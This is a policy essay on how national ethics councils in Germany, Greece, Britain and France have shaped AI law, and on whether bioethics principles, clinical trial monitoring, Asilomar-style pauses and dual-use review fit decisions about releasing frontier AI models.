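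EU officials knew of the German scale, which the European Commission mentioned in its February 2020 white paper on AI, in a passage about what member states were doing. But the white paper proposed only two categories, high-risk and other. The German government objected that this was inadequate and asked for a new classification. A year later, the Commission's draft had more levels.

That sequence suggests influence, but the idea of grading AI by risk had other sources. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI had called for a risk-based approach in June 2019, four months before the German report, and EU law on medical devices had long sorted products into classes by risk. The AI Act would almost certainly have graded systems by risk without the German report, though the report may have helped to persuade the Commission that two grades were too few. The report passes the tests of timing and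 citation, partly passes on match, and perhaps passes on the counterfactual.

The German Ethics Council's 2023 opinion on humans and machines is a much weaker example of advice changing the law. Its main recommendation, that a person must always make the final decision and take responsibility for it, resembles the AI Act's requirement of human oversight for high-risk systems. But that requirement was already in the April 2021 draft, almost two years before the council published its opinion, so the opinion cannot be its source. Members of the Bundestag may still quote the opinion in debates, and it could make them take oversight more seriously.

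The council's idea that officials should have to justify following a program would be a better candidate for influence on the law, but the AI Act does not include it. The Act requires that people who oversee high-risk systems be able to override them and know about automation bias, but agreeing with the machine is still easier. The opinion therefore does not show influence on the Act, because the timing is wrong for its familiar part and the new part was not adopted. The Bundestag's president had not asked for draft rules, so it would be a little unfair to judge the opinion only by its effect on the law.

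### Greece: a consultative role without visible advice

In 2022 Greece passed its first general law on AI, Law 4961/2022. It requires public bodies to assess the impact of an AI system before they use it, and employers to tell workers about systems that affect them. The law also gave the National Commission for Bioethics and Technoethics a consultative role, so ministers did not have to follow its advice.

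There is little published evidence that this role mattered. Judging by their titles, none of the commission's three AI opinions is about the impact assessments or the workplace rules. Commission members may have advised ministers in meetings, which a catalogue of opinions would not record. But unpublished advice fails the test of match by default, and legislators cannot cite it. The 2026 law that applies the AI Act then left the commission out.

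The Greek commission has better formal access to legislators than the German Ethics Council, because it can comment on bills and join drafting committees. But these rights probably help it little, because it is so short of staff that it has to choose between commenting on a bill and finishing an opinion.

### Britain: principles in a voluntary code

In 2015 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics published principles for projects that use health data: respect for persons, respect for human rights, participation by the people concerned, and a duty to account for decisions. The Department of Health and Social Care adopted them in its code of conduct for data-driven health technology, which it issued in draft in 2018 and updated in 2019. The code set out what the health service expected of companies, such as explaining what an algorithm does and how they had shown that it works.

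This case clearly meets the tests of timing, match and citation, since the government named the Council and adopted its list of principles. The evidence that the Council's advice made a difference is weaker. The government wanted a code because companies were offering AI products to the NHS and buyers needed a way to compare them, so it would have written one without the Council. The Council's principles formed the code's ethical preamble, while most of the practical requirements concerned evidence, data protection and security.

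The code was voluntary, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law, although it might then have found it harder to sell to hospitals. In 2021 the government turned the code into a guide to good practice. The Council's text may have got in so easily because the code was voluntary. A department can copy four principles into guidance without asking parliament, and nobody has a strong reason to object.

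The Nuffield Council on Bioethics has since tried to reach officials earlier. A researcher on secondment from the interview project developed a rapid ethics assessment to help officials spot ethical problems while they are still working on a policy. This responds to the complaint that ethics is too slow. But if officials fill it in and never speak to an ethicist, it could become the sort of checklist that some of the British interviewees called reductive.

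### Marking what AI produces

The French pilot committee for digital ethics recommended in June 2023 that the law require watermarks in text written by language models. The final AI Act, which EU negotiators agreed on that December, requires providers of generative systems to add machine-readable marks to text, images, audio and video so that others can detect that they are artificial. The Commission's 2021 draft required people to disclose deepfakes but did not require providers to mark what their systems produced.

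The AI Act also requires the technical solution to be robust and interoperable, as far as this is technically feasible. These are roughly the two properties that the pilot committee wanted a watermark to have, and the feasibility condition fits the committee's doubts about achieving both at once.

The French committee's opinion came before the EU's AI Act was final and matches what the Act requires, but the Act does not cite the committee, and EU negotiators would probably have included the requirement without its advice. Marking AI-generated content was already a widespread idea by mid-2023. China had required providers to do it since January of that year. American computer scientists published a watermarking method for language models the same month, and in July seven large AI companies promised the White House that they would develop ways to mark AI-generated audio and images.

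### The only case about frontier AI

Among these cases, only the opinion with the watermark proposal was about what were then frontier AI models. The CCNE was thinking of software that reads scans, the British code covered products for the NHS, and the Data Ethics Commission was thinking of systems with a known use.

Besides the watermark, the pilot committee made two larger proposals about such models. One was on testing, and the committee largely got what it had asked for, since the AI Act makes testing compulsory for models with systemic risk. However, the European Parliament had voted for testing duties on foundation models on 14 June 2023, sixteen days before the committee adopted its opinion. The idea was therefore already in the negotiations, though the committee's support may have been welcome.

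The committee also wanted the AI Act to classify foundation models on the market as high-risk. The Act did not do so, and France was among the main opponents of strict rules. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy jointly argued that developers of foundation models should follow codes of conduct instead of binding new requirements. This was nearly the opposite of what the pilot committee had recommended to the French government five months earlier. The government wanted to protect European AI companies, including the French start-up Mistral, and the committee's opinion had little influence by comparison.

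The pilot committee worked at a minister's request and on the minister's timetable. The CCNE, a more independent body, had more success, with a modest rule that cost no important company much money. This fits badly with the idea that closeness to government brings influence.

### Does a fixed date help?

France is the only one of the four countries where an ethics council has a regular place in the making of a law. The bioethics law of 2011 required parliament to re-examine the subject within seven years. Before parliament does so, the CCNE has to organise public debates and present a report to the parliamentary office for science and technology, which has to evaluate it. In 2018 the office gave this task to a deputy and a senator, according to the Assemblée nationale. The bill reached parliament a year after the deadline and became law two years after that, but the members of parliament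 who dealt with it could hardly avoid the CCNE's views.

A scheduled review helps most with subjects that few politicians care about. The government would probably not have introduced a bill just to make doctors tell patients about the software they use, but the bioethics bill was coming anyway, so the health ministry only had to add an article. The CCNE had objected to the use of functional MRI in court nine years before the same bill gave lawmakers an opportunity to act on it.

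The comparison has weaknesses. Only one country has such a calendar, and by 2018 its council had 35 years of standing, which may explain its influence as much as the calendar does. The Data Ethics Commission had no guaranteed place in any legislature, yet it may have affected a far more important law because it reported a few months before the European Commission began to write one. A council cannot count on such timing, however.

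The French calendar also covers only biology, medicine and health. An article on medical devices fit within that scope, but one on general-purpose models would not fit easily, and those models are mostly the EU's responsibility. The AI Act requires the European Commission to consider every year whether to change the lists of banned and high-risk uses. Ethics councils have much to say on these questions, but the Act does not give them a place in that review.

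## Do the principles of bioethics work for frontier AI?

Ethics councils would apply the reasoning they developed for embryos, clinical trials and organ donation to frontier AI. The best-known summary of that reasoning is the four principles that the American philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. Respect for autonomy means letting competent people make their own informed decisions. Beneficence means doing good, and non-maleficence means avoiding harm. Justice means sharing benefits, burdens and costs fairly.

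None of the four principles automatically outranks the others. If a patient refuses a blood transfusion that she needs to survive, her doctor has to choose between autonomy and beneficence. People who use the principles therefore have to specify what each one requires in a particular kind of case, then balance them where they conflict. Most legal systems now let a competent adult refuse the transfusion, but judges and legislators had to decide that because the principles alone did not settle it.

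### How medicine puts the principles into practice

Doctors follow procedures that other people wrote with the principles in mind, and rarely consult the principles directly. A surgeon, for instance, has to explain an operation and its risks before the patient consents.

In research, a committee reviews the plan before anyone takes part. eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, the online text of the American rule, lists what it must establish. Researchers must minimise the risks, and the remaining risks must be reasonable in relation to the benefits for participants and the importance of the knowledge sought. Researchers must also choose participants fairly, obtain each person's informed consent and, where appropriate, monitor the data for signs of danger. This list covers all four principles. Fair selection, for example, makes it harder to place the risks on poor people, as the Tuskegee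 study did.

Drug trials then proceed in stages. Phase I tests a drug's basic toxicity in people without the disease, and phases II and III test its safety and effectiveness in patients (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024, *An FDA for AI?*). The regulator sees the results and can keep the drug off the market.

During a large trial, a monitoring committee of outside experts may also examine the results as they come in. The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Establishment and Operation of Clinical Trial Data Monitoring Committees* (2006) traces the formal version of this idea to a group that advised the National Institutes of Health in 1967. The group wanted outsiders to review early results because the people who design a trial may not judge them objectively. The sponsor can also schedule pauses so that the committee sees what happened to one group of participants before the next enrols.

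Researchers normally agree before the trial how large a difference between the groups would justify ending it early. They need this stopping rule because anyone who checks the data often enough will eventually see a difference that arose by chance. According to King & Spalding's *FDA issues draft guidance on use of data monitoring committees*, which summarises a 2024 draft, the threshold is usually lower for stopping because of harm than for stopping because the drug works.

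Medicine does not always live up to its own procedures. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had completed only 26 of the 85 follow-up studies they had promised.

### Four principles become five, then six

Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, compared six sets of AI principles from 2017 and 2018, including sets from the European Group on Ethics, a House of Lords committee and a conference at Asilomar in California. They fitted all 47 principles under the four headings of bioethics and a fifth, explicability, which covers how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works.

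The five principles fit AI less well than they seem to, because they are broad enough to cover almost anything. Floridi and Cowls, for example, put privacy, an AI arms race and AI that improves itself under non-maleficence. They also admit that different documents often use the same words to mean different things, and that the documents don't make clear whether the people who build AI or the technology itself should avoid doing harm.

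The principle of autonomy changed meaning when it moved from medicine to AI. In medicine, it protects patients, mainly from doctors who think they know better. Floridi and Cowls use it to mean that people in general should choose which decisions to hand over to a machine and be able to take them back, as a pilot can switch off the autopilot. A doctor who overrules a program without asking her patient keeps a human in control but doesn't respect the patient's autonomy.

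This framework had well-placed supporters. Effy Vayena, who later chaired the Greek commission, and Raja Chatila, who now sits on France's digital committee, helped write an earlier version, *AI4People* (Floridi, Cowls and colleagues, 2018). In 2019 the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI adopted a similar list: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. It left out beneficence, which may not be a great loss, since companies already readily promote the benefits of their products.

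In June 2021, the World Health Organization published six principles for AI in health, which are listed in a publication by the UN's telecommunications agency (ITU, 2022). They say that AI should protect human autonomy, serve people's well-being and safety, be possible to understand, leave somebody responsible for what it does, include everyone fairly, and be "responsive and sustainable".

Compared with Floridi and Cowls, the WHO merged doing good with avoiding harm and split explicability in two. It kept both meanings of autonomy, that humans should stay in control of medical decisions and that patients should give valid informed consent. According to BioDiritto's *World Health Organization guidance on artificial intelligence for health*, the WHO has since written separate guidance on large multi-modal models, which are general systems that handle several kinds of input, such as text and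 images. But the WHO's guidance is about health care, so it doesn't cover a person who loses her savings to a hacker using an AI model.

### Mittelstadt's objections, seven years later

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) accepted that AI ethics had converged on something close to the medical principles. By then, at least 84 initiatives had published principles or similar statements for AI. He gave four reasons to doubt that principles would work in AI as they had in medicine.

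His first objection is that AI developers have no common aim and no equivalent of a patient. Doctors may disagree about what health is, but they share the goal of promoting it, and the law obliges them to put the patient's interests first. Developers mostly work for companies whose main legal duty is to shareholders. Without a shared aim, weighing one principle against another becomes a contest between interests.

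The law has changed this only a little. The EU AI Act makes providers of the riskiest general-purpose models assess and reduce the dangers, but does not oblige them to put anyone else's interests ahead of their own. But loyalty like a doctor's to a patient would be the wrong remedy for frontier AI. The closest equivalent to a patient is the user, and a developer that put its users first would help the hackers among them. Public health is a better model, since its officials protect a whole population and sometimes restrict one person for the sake of others.

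Mittelstadt's second objection is that AI lacks a professional history. Doctors have spent centuries working out what a good doctor does, whereas AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable account of good practice. This is true, but medicine adopted its present ethics quite late. The American Medical Association's first code, from 1847, was paternalistic. Respect for autonomy gained ground after the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the Nazi experiments, and after the Tuskegee syphilis study. Defenders of principles add that stating a principle can help change a profession, even if the principle is too vague to follow as a rule. Paternalism declined partly because medical schools taught students to respect autonomy.

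AI developers may change in a similar way, but they are unlikely to do so as fast as the models improve. Mittelstadt proposed licensing people who build high-risk systems, but developers still do not need a licence. The variety of developers matters less at the frontier, where a few companies do the work and regulators know who they are.

His third objection concerns method. People who agree that AI should be "fair" may hold incompatible views of fairness, and they discover this only when somebody has to build something. Medicine has ethics committees, precedents and detailed codes to handle such disagreements. AI developers' best reply is their safety frameworks, which turn "avoid harm" into tests that a model can fail. A company lists dangerous abilities, sets a threshold for each, tests its models against them and decides in advance which safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. OpenAI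 used such a framework to rate GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber risk.

But the frameworks cover only a few dangers, and each company sets its own thresholds. OpenAI's April 2025 version allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. A drug regulator would not relax its standards for one company because another had sold a dangerous drug.

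The last objection is that nobody holds developers to account. A negligent doctor can lose her licence, and her patient can sue. Mittelstadt cites a study in which the code of ethics of the ACM, a leading association for computing professionals, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. He also cites an analysis of many studies, which found that codes reduce unethical behaviour only where organisations build them into their culture and enforce them.

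This objection is the most out of date. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models and order them to withdraw a model. Mittelstadt wrote that the principles of AI ethics could count as a success if they led to a regulatory framework with clear duties towards users and the people whose data developers use. The AI Act partly provides such a framework. But frontier models, unlike drugs, do not need approval from an EU authority before release. People harmed by AI also have less protection than patients. New EU product liability rules, which cover software, apply from 9 December 2026, but someone harmed in an AI-assisted attack would still have to show that the model was defective.

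### One decision: releasing a model that can hack

In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards. Without those safeguards, the model could break into a well-defended test network. A developer could instead give such a model to network defenders first, or hold it back. The four principles of bioethics help with this choice, but none of them settles it.

Beneficence favours some kind of release, because defenders can use the same hacking skill to find weaknesses they can repair. Out of Control's opinion piece *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that delaying a frontier model could do more harm than delaying a treatment for a disease, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. That is a good argument against a long ban on the entire model but a weaker one for giving everyone the hacking ability, since a developer can block help with break-ins while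 still offering help with medical scans and translation.

Non-maleficence rules out carelessness. The developer should test the model, build safeguards that withstand serious attempts to get around them, and watch for misuse. It should also keep the model on its own servers so that a recall remains possible. Some risk will remain, though someone other than the developer would carry out any attack. Doctors face a similar problem when they prescribe opioids that patients may sell. They still treat pain, but they limit the dose and look for signs of abuse. How much remaining risk is acceptable depends on the benefits, which means weighing non-maleficence against beneficence.

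Justice matters most in deciding who gets the model first, since small hospitals would carry more of the risk than the security firms that profit. A fair plan would give poorly protected organisations early access, help with repairs, and perhaps money from the developer if the safeguards fail. But early access conflicts with caution, because each additional organisation that has the model is another place where someone could steal or misuse it. Limiting early access to a few big companies would reduce that risk but leave the weakest defenders without help.

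Autonomy is the hardest principle to apply. Customers accept the terms of use, and security researchers can reasonably complain that safeguards block legitimate work, but the people harmed by misuse never consented to anything. A patient whose hospital loses its records to such misuse cannot opt out of living in a world with the model, and no developer could ask eight billion people for permission. If every affected person had a veto, nobody could release any powerful technology, but if consent does not matter, the principle that did most to reform medicine has nothing to contribute.

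Medicine has dealt with a version of this problem when testing treatments on people who cannot consent, such as patients whose hearts have stopped. American rules allow such tests in life-threatening emergencies, but researchers must consult the community beforehand, announce their plans publicly and have an independent monitoring committee. FDA regulations require such a committee only for emergency research without consent, and the agency recommends one for other trials.

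A developer could copy the three conditions for emergency research by consulting people who depend on vulnerable networks, publishing the risks before release, and letting outsiders see reports of misuse. The analogy is imperfect, because emergency research must also offer its participants a prospect of benefit. A patient whose hospital has a vulnerable network may gain from better defences, but she may also bear the risk without any benefit.

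### What a research ethics committee would leave out

Under the American rule, an ordinary research ethics committee making this decision should not consider the "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". This makes sense for a drug trial, where a committee could otherwise block a study because it disliked the policies that might follow. For a model that can hack, the rule would exclude most of the effects relevant to the decision.

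The committees do better with university research that uses AI. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes an Oxford workshop in March 2024 where researchers and committee members generally agreed that the usual principles still apply. They worried more that reviews were too slow for projects whose methods change along the way, and suggested periodic reviews and a panel of AI experts. Knight, Shibani and Vincent (2024), in *Ethical AI governance*, studied the applications to one university's committee and also concluded that the existing system can handle AI research.

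But both studies concern universities. Shaw, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *Research ethics and artificial intelligence for global health*, point out that in some countries companies' research falls outside ethics review, and that committees struggle with harm to groups rather than to individual participants. Researchers may not see wider harm as their responsibility either. Samuel, Chubb and Derrick (2021), in *Boundaries Between Research Ethics and Ethical Research Use*, interviewed 18 people who use AI to study public health. When asked about the ethics of their own work, they talked mostly about protecting data, which would not stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. One had no serious concerns because the data were anonymous.

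### Two ways to expect a thousand deaths

Even if a committee wanted to consider misuse, medicine's methods would suit some dangers much better than others. The invented numbers below illustrate why.

Suppose a new technology exposes a billion people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. In one version, the risks are independent, like the risk of a rare allergic reaction. In the other, there is a one-in-a-million chance of a single event that kills all billion people. The expected number of deaths is 1,000 in both versions.

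| | Independent risks | One shared event |
|---|---|---|
| Risk to each person | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Likely number of deaths | Between 900 and 1,100 | None |
| Worst realistic case | Slightly over 1,100 deaths | A billion deaths |
| Deaths among the first 10 million users | About 10 | Almost certainly none |

Now suppose that the developer releases the technology in stages, beginning with 10 million people. If the risks are independent, about ten of them will die, and the chance that nobody dies is less than one in 20,000. A monitoring committee that notices the ten deaths can stop the release, which would prevent about 990 deaths among the remaining 990 million people. The committee would have to distinguish the ten deaths from the roughly 80,000 that occur every year in a group of that size. Ten deaths from an unusual liver failure would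 stand out, but ten extra deaths from heart attacks would not.

If the risk is shared, each of the first three stages will almost certainly go perfectly. The committee will see no deaths, and its data will look the same as data for a safe product. If the event does happen, stopping will be too late to protect anyone. The FDA's guidance says that a committee may have no meaningful effect on a trial that ends quickly, and a shared catastrophe is the extreme case.

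Larger trials do not solve the problem. If three million people take a drug and none dies, researchers can be 95% confident that the risk of death is below one in a million, provided that the individual risks are independent. But for an event that would affect everyone at once, there is only one world to observe, so each year without it adds only one observation.

Consent does not distinguish the two versions either. In both, each person faces the same one-in-a-million risk, about the same as from a long car journey, and could sensibly accept it. Yet a government has good reason to treat them differently. A society can recover from a thousand deaths, compensate the families and improve the product, but it may not recover from a billion. Some people would still prefer the shared risk, because probably nobody would die, which gives an ethics council a real disagreement to discuss.

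### Why trials assume independent harm

Carpenter and Ezell list the conditions that make drug approval possible, and several of them amount to a requirement that harms occur independently. Regulators usually know what can go wrong and where to look, for example at the liver. Harmful reactions occur often enough in a trial to detect statistically. Every patient takes the same molecule, so data from thousands of people can be combined.

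Frontier AI meets these conditions poorly. Customers can modify a model or connect it to new tools, so the product that causes harm may differ from the one the developer tested. Testers can look only for dangers they have imagined. Carpenter and Ezell compare this with bank stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. They also note that a failed drug usually goes unused, whereas someone may steal a model that its developer decided not to release. They leave open the possibility of approval for AI, but say it would need better tests and much more openness from companies.

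Hacking involves both patterns. If criminals use a model to rob one small firm after another, the developer can tighten its safeguards as the victims' reports accumulate. A self-spreading program is closer to the shared event. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm, which had nothing to do with AI, disrupted at least 81 of the 236 health service trusts in England within days, too fast for anyone to learn much from the first ten hospitals in time to help the rest.

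Medicine's methods do fit frontier AI where harm accumulates case by case, as it mostly does in hospitals. In *Ethical Governance of Medical AI Agents*, Bisson et al. (2026) ask how doctors can uphold the four principles when AI agents help make clinical decisions with little or no real-time human supervision. In *AI Ethics 2.0*, Liao and Blumenthal-Barby (2026) argue that approving such systems once is not enough, because they change after a hospital installs them and affect one another. They want hospitals to have standing bodies that can suspend or withdraw an AI system, and they want clinicians to be able to report failures without punishment.

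Their example of Hippocratic AI, whose voice agents phone patients, shows what monitoring could achieve. The agents have had more than 115 million interactions with patients. If one interaction in a million had led to a death, about 115 patients would have died, enough for hospitals to detect the problem if they kept track. But only 18% of American health systems have an organisation-wide strategy for governing AI, so many might not notice.

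### The scientists who paused

Bioethics also has experience with dangers that a trial cannot reveal. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining genes from different organisms, because they feared that altered bacteria could escape from a laboratory and spread disease. Nobody had been hurt, and nobody knew how likely such an accident was.

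In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar to decide how to continue recombinant DNA research. They matched precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work needed only ordinary care, while riskier work needed sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. They ruled out some experiments for the time being as too dangerous. The National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as evidence accumulated that the risks were lower than the scientists had feared.

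This approach suits shared risks because it applies before anyone is harmed. It has already influenced AI. Anthropic's first safety framework, in 2023, modelled its levels of precaution on laboratory biosafety levels. The 2017 conference that produced one of Floridi and Cowls's six documents also took place at Asilomar, but it ended with a list of principles and no pause or containment rules.

The conditions of 1975 are harder to reproduce. Most of the research depended on public grants, so the National Institutes of Health could enforce its guidelines by withholding money, and few scientists yet had a commercial reason to hurry. Frontier AI companies, by contrast, depend on investors and face commercial rivals. Biologists could also make their bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, but AI developers have no equally dependable way to disable a stolen model.

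Asilomar was not a model of public participation, either. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic modification of people off the agenda to concentrate on safety. The public had a say later, at least in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council halted the riskier experiments in 1976 and asked a board of local residents to study them. The residents questioned scientists for months and then allowed the research with extra safeguards. Their work is a better precedent for ethics councils than the conference, because it shows that laypeople can judge a technical risk if they get enough time and access to experts.

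### Research that others could misuse

Committees that review dual-use research consider whether outsiders could misuse it, which American research ethics committees do not. The best-known case began in 2011, when two teams, in the Netherlands and the United States, made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for humans in flu research. The results could help doctors watch for a pandemic, but could also help someone start one. In December the US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out details that would allow others to repeat the work. Flu researchers then paused such experiments.

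In March 2012 the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to support publishing the American team's paper and twelve to six to support publishing the Dutch team's. Both papers appeared in full that year. The US government stopped funding some research of this type in 2014 and resumed in 2017 with a special review for the most dangerous projects.

The case resembles the release of a hacking model quite closely. The board had to weigh real benefits against an unlikely disaster that strangers might cause, with no useful statistics. It considered compromises between publishing everything and publishing nothing, including giving the details only to researchers who needed them, but nobody could set up a workable system for that in time. AI developers can restrict access more easily, since a company that keeps a model on its own servers can check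 who uses it, watch what they do and cut them off. A journal has no control over a method once it is printed. A downloadable model is much more like the printed method, and the French pilot committee relied on this comparison when it wrote about open release in 2023.

Dual-use review has weaknesses too. The American board could only advise, and the government's main leverage was again its research funding. The split vote shows that experts who study the same papers can disagree about whether a risk is worth taking. But the board had members who understood both virology and security, and it saw specific papers before publication. Ethics councils usually lack both advantages when they consider AI.

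### Could an AI system have interests?

All these precedents concern harm to people. Bioethicists have also spent decades arguing about whether embryos and animals have moral status, meaning that others must take their interests into account for their own sake. The German Ethics Council argued that machines cannot act in the strict sense or bear responsibility, but this does not settle whether they could have moral status. Babies and mice cannot bear responsibility either, yet it is wrong to torture them because they can suffer, or because things can go well or badly for them. The Montreal Declaration, one of the documents Floridi and Cowls studied, already refers to "the well-being of all sentient creatures", which would include a sentient machine if one existed.

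A country can make rules on a moral question without agreeing on the answer, as Britain did with embryo research. In 1984 the members of Mary Warnock's inquiry could not agree on what an embryo is owed, and some opposed all research on embryos. The majority proposed allowing it for up to 14 days after fertilisation, shortly before the first trace of the spinal cord normally appears. Parliament adopted the limit in 1990. People with different beliefs could accept it, and it was easy to check whether a laboratory had obeyed.

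This method carries over to AI better than the limit itself does. No known event in a model's training corresponds to the fourteenth day. Regulators can count the computing operations used in training, as the AI Act does to identify models with systemic risk, so a line at 10^25 operations would be easy to check. But there is no evidence that any number of operations produces feelings.

Debates about animals offer a way to handle uncertainty about sentience. In 2022 Britain extended its animal welfare law to octopuses, crabs and lobsters after a review of the evidence that they are sentient, without waiting for proof. The evidence included findings about their nervous systems and their behaviour. Hermit crabs given small electric shocks, for instance, are less likely to abandon a shell of a kind they prefer than one they like less, which suggests that they weigh the shock against the shell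 rather than just reacting by reflex.

Such evidence is much harder to interpret in a language model, which has learned from enormous amounts of human writing and can describe pain convincingly whether or not it feels anything. A crab's behaviour is better evidence because the crab has never read about pain. An animal ethics committee can also count the mice in a study, but with a language model it is unclear whether the individual would be the model, one running copy of it, or a single conversation.

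Precautions that place little burden on users may still be worthwhile. In August 2025, for example, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, partly in case the models have welfare that matters. More demanding protections could conflict with safety, since testers provoke models, confine them and remove their safeguards, and developers delete or retrain models that behave dangerously. The rules for animal experiments suggest how to approach this conflict. Under those rules, researchers should replace animals where they can, use fewer of them, and reduce their suffering, but they may still perform an experiment whose expected benefits justify the harm. If AI systems turned out to have interests, a council could apply the same standard to safety research, and there would be a strong case for allowing an experiment that prevented an attack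 on hospitals.
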